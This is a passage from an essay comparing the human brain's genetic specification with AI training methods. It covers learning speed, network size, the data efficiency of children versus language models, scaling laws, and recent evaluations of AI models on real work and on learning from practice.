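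Byrnes thinks this part would be easy. He suggests a simulated world where the young AI can move around and stack blocks, plus free access to the internet, especially YouTube. He expects it to learn more than 100 times as fast as a person and to reach adult ability in perhaps a couple of weeks. At 100 times human speed, 15 years of experience would take 55 days. Fitting it into two weeks would require nearly 400 times human speed.

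A computer can simulate blocks that quickly, but it can't make a human teacher talk 400 times as fast. Developers can partly avoid this limit by using language models to simulate the people, as some already do when training AI assistants. It is less clear how well an AI could learn this way about things the simulated people get wrong.

Progress would probably be gradual and uneven, with new abilities appearing wherever someone had built a good training environment. Reinforcement learning for language models has followed this pattern so far. Much of it has focused on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers. The order of training seems to matter less to these models than the supply of good tasks, and hand-made curricula brought little consistent benefit in the BabyLM contests. But a learner that couldn't shuffle its experience might depend much more on order.

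### More of the same tissue

Most of the well-studied genetic changes in the human lineage add neurons or slow development. If these changes are typical, someone who had built the equivalent of a chimpanzee's brain could reach human level mainly by making it bigger. Progress would then depend on how quickly developers could get more chips, electricity and money.

Steady growth can still produce a sudden change in what a system does. Hanson suggests that our ancestors crossed a threshold when they could reliably copy one another's behaviour. Useful practices could then build up over generations without much further change to the brain. An AI that became just good enough to learn from its colleagues might improve in a similar way.

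However, size helps only if the right parts grow. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. An AI developer would also need to start from the equivalent of a chimpanzee's brain, which could contain most of the missing learning rules, architecture and rewards.

Network size may already limit some kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. The computer in many recent Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at four bits each. The human brain has at least 3,000 times as many synapses, although a synapse isn't equivalent to a weight and driving doesn't require all of the brain's abilities.

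### What AI can do without the brain's specification

The leading language models of 2026 learn by backpropagation and use transformers, a design that was little influenced by the brain. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave such models tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

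In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Completing about two-thirds of what a task requires doesn't mean a model can take over two-thirds of the job, since someone has to find and fix the rest. Even so, a system that can do this much expert work shows that very capable AI can be built without copying the brain.

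The results don't show that this route will lead all the way to human-level AI. Byrnes predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He thinks they depend on imitating human text, and that a system that has to go beyond existing knowledge needs to keep learning as it works.

That weakness is now less clear-cut. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models improved with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) reports that three newer models have since improved substantially over ten games, almost as much as people do. Ten games are a much smaller challenge than years of building a company, but a limitation that shrank this much within months is weak evidence that AI needs an entirely new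 learning algorithm.

### Why does a child need so few words?

A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. Developers train large open models on about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 11 to 30 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. That is at least 100,000 times as many words as the child hears.

The comparison exaggerates the child's advantage, because the model also learns law, medicine and dozens of programming languages. Developers also had little reason to use less text while more was easy to get. Repeating the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text, but new text was usually the better option.

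Byrnes points out that people who are born blind are generally just as intelligent as those who can see, so plentiful visual data can't be the main reason that children need so few words. Measured in bits, sighted children do receive more data than the model. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pig cells, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Over 12 years, allowing for sleep and for the overlap between the two eyes, that comes to about 300 terabytes, compared with roughly 20 terabytes for 40 trillion tokens of text.

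Each candidate offers its own explanation:

| Main content of the genome | Why a child might need fewer words |
|---|---|
| Learning rule | Each experience changes the brain in a more useful way |
| Architecture | Inherited structure rules out many wrong guesses |
| Rewards | Curiosity and social interest lead the child to informative situations |
| Timing | New experiences arrive when the child is ready for them |
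| More tissue | A larger network gets more from each example |

For size, researchers can estimate the effect. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how a language model's loss depends on its number of weights, N, and its number of training tokens, D. With exponents from a corrected analysis in 2024, the relationship is roughly:

loss = minimum + A / N^0.35 + B / D^0.37

A and B are constants. In a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, the terms containing N and D are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the N term, so the D term could double without increasing the loss. The amount of text could then fall by a factor of 2^(1/0.37), or about 6.5. Model size therefore explains very little of a 100,000-fold gap, unless brains follow a different law.

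*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes that they do. In this account, a brain is extremely large for the amount of data it gets, and its synapses change in very big steps. Such a network would perform badly for a long time and memorise little, but would eventually find a solution that works well in new situations. The idea came from an article about childhood amnesia, adults' inability to remember their earliest years. It is still a proposal, and because it combines size with a setting of the learning rule, it wouldn't favour only one of the candidates even if it worked.

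Video games show how several explanations can apply at once. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 beat a human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. It learned a model of each game, used the model to plan ahead, and reused old experience to learn more from it. A better algorithm can therefore let a network trained by backpropagation learn from far less experience. But in Private Eye, which requires long exploration, the program scored about 100 points against about 70,000 for the human, so planning did not make up for not knowing what was worth exploring.

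In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the appearance of a simple game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders, keys and monsters. The time people needed to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20. Much of their usual speed evidently comes from what they already expect when they start. Some of those expectations could be inherited, but others, such as expecting a key to open a door, must come from years of earlier learning.
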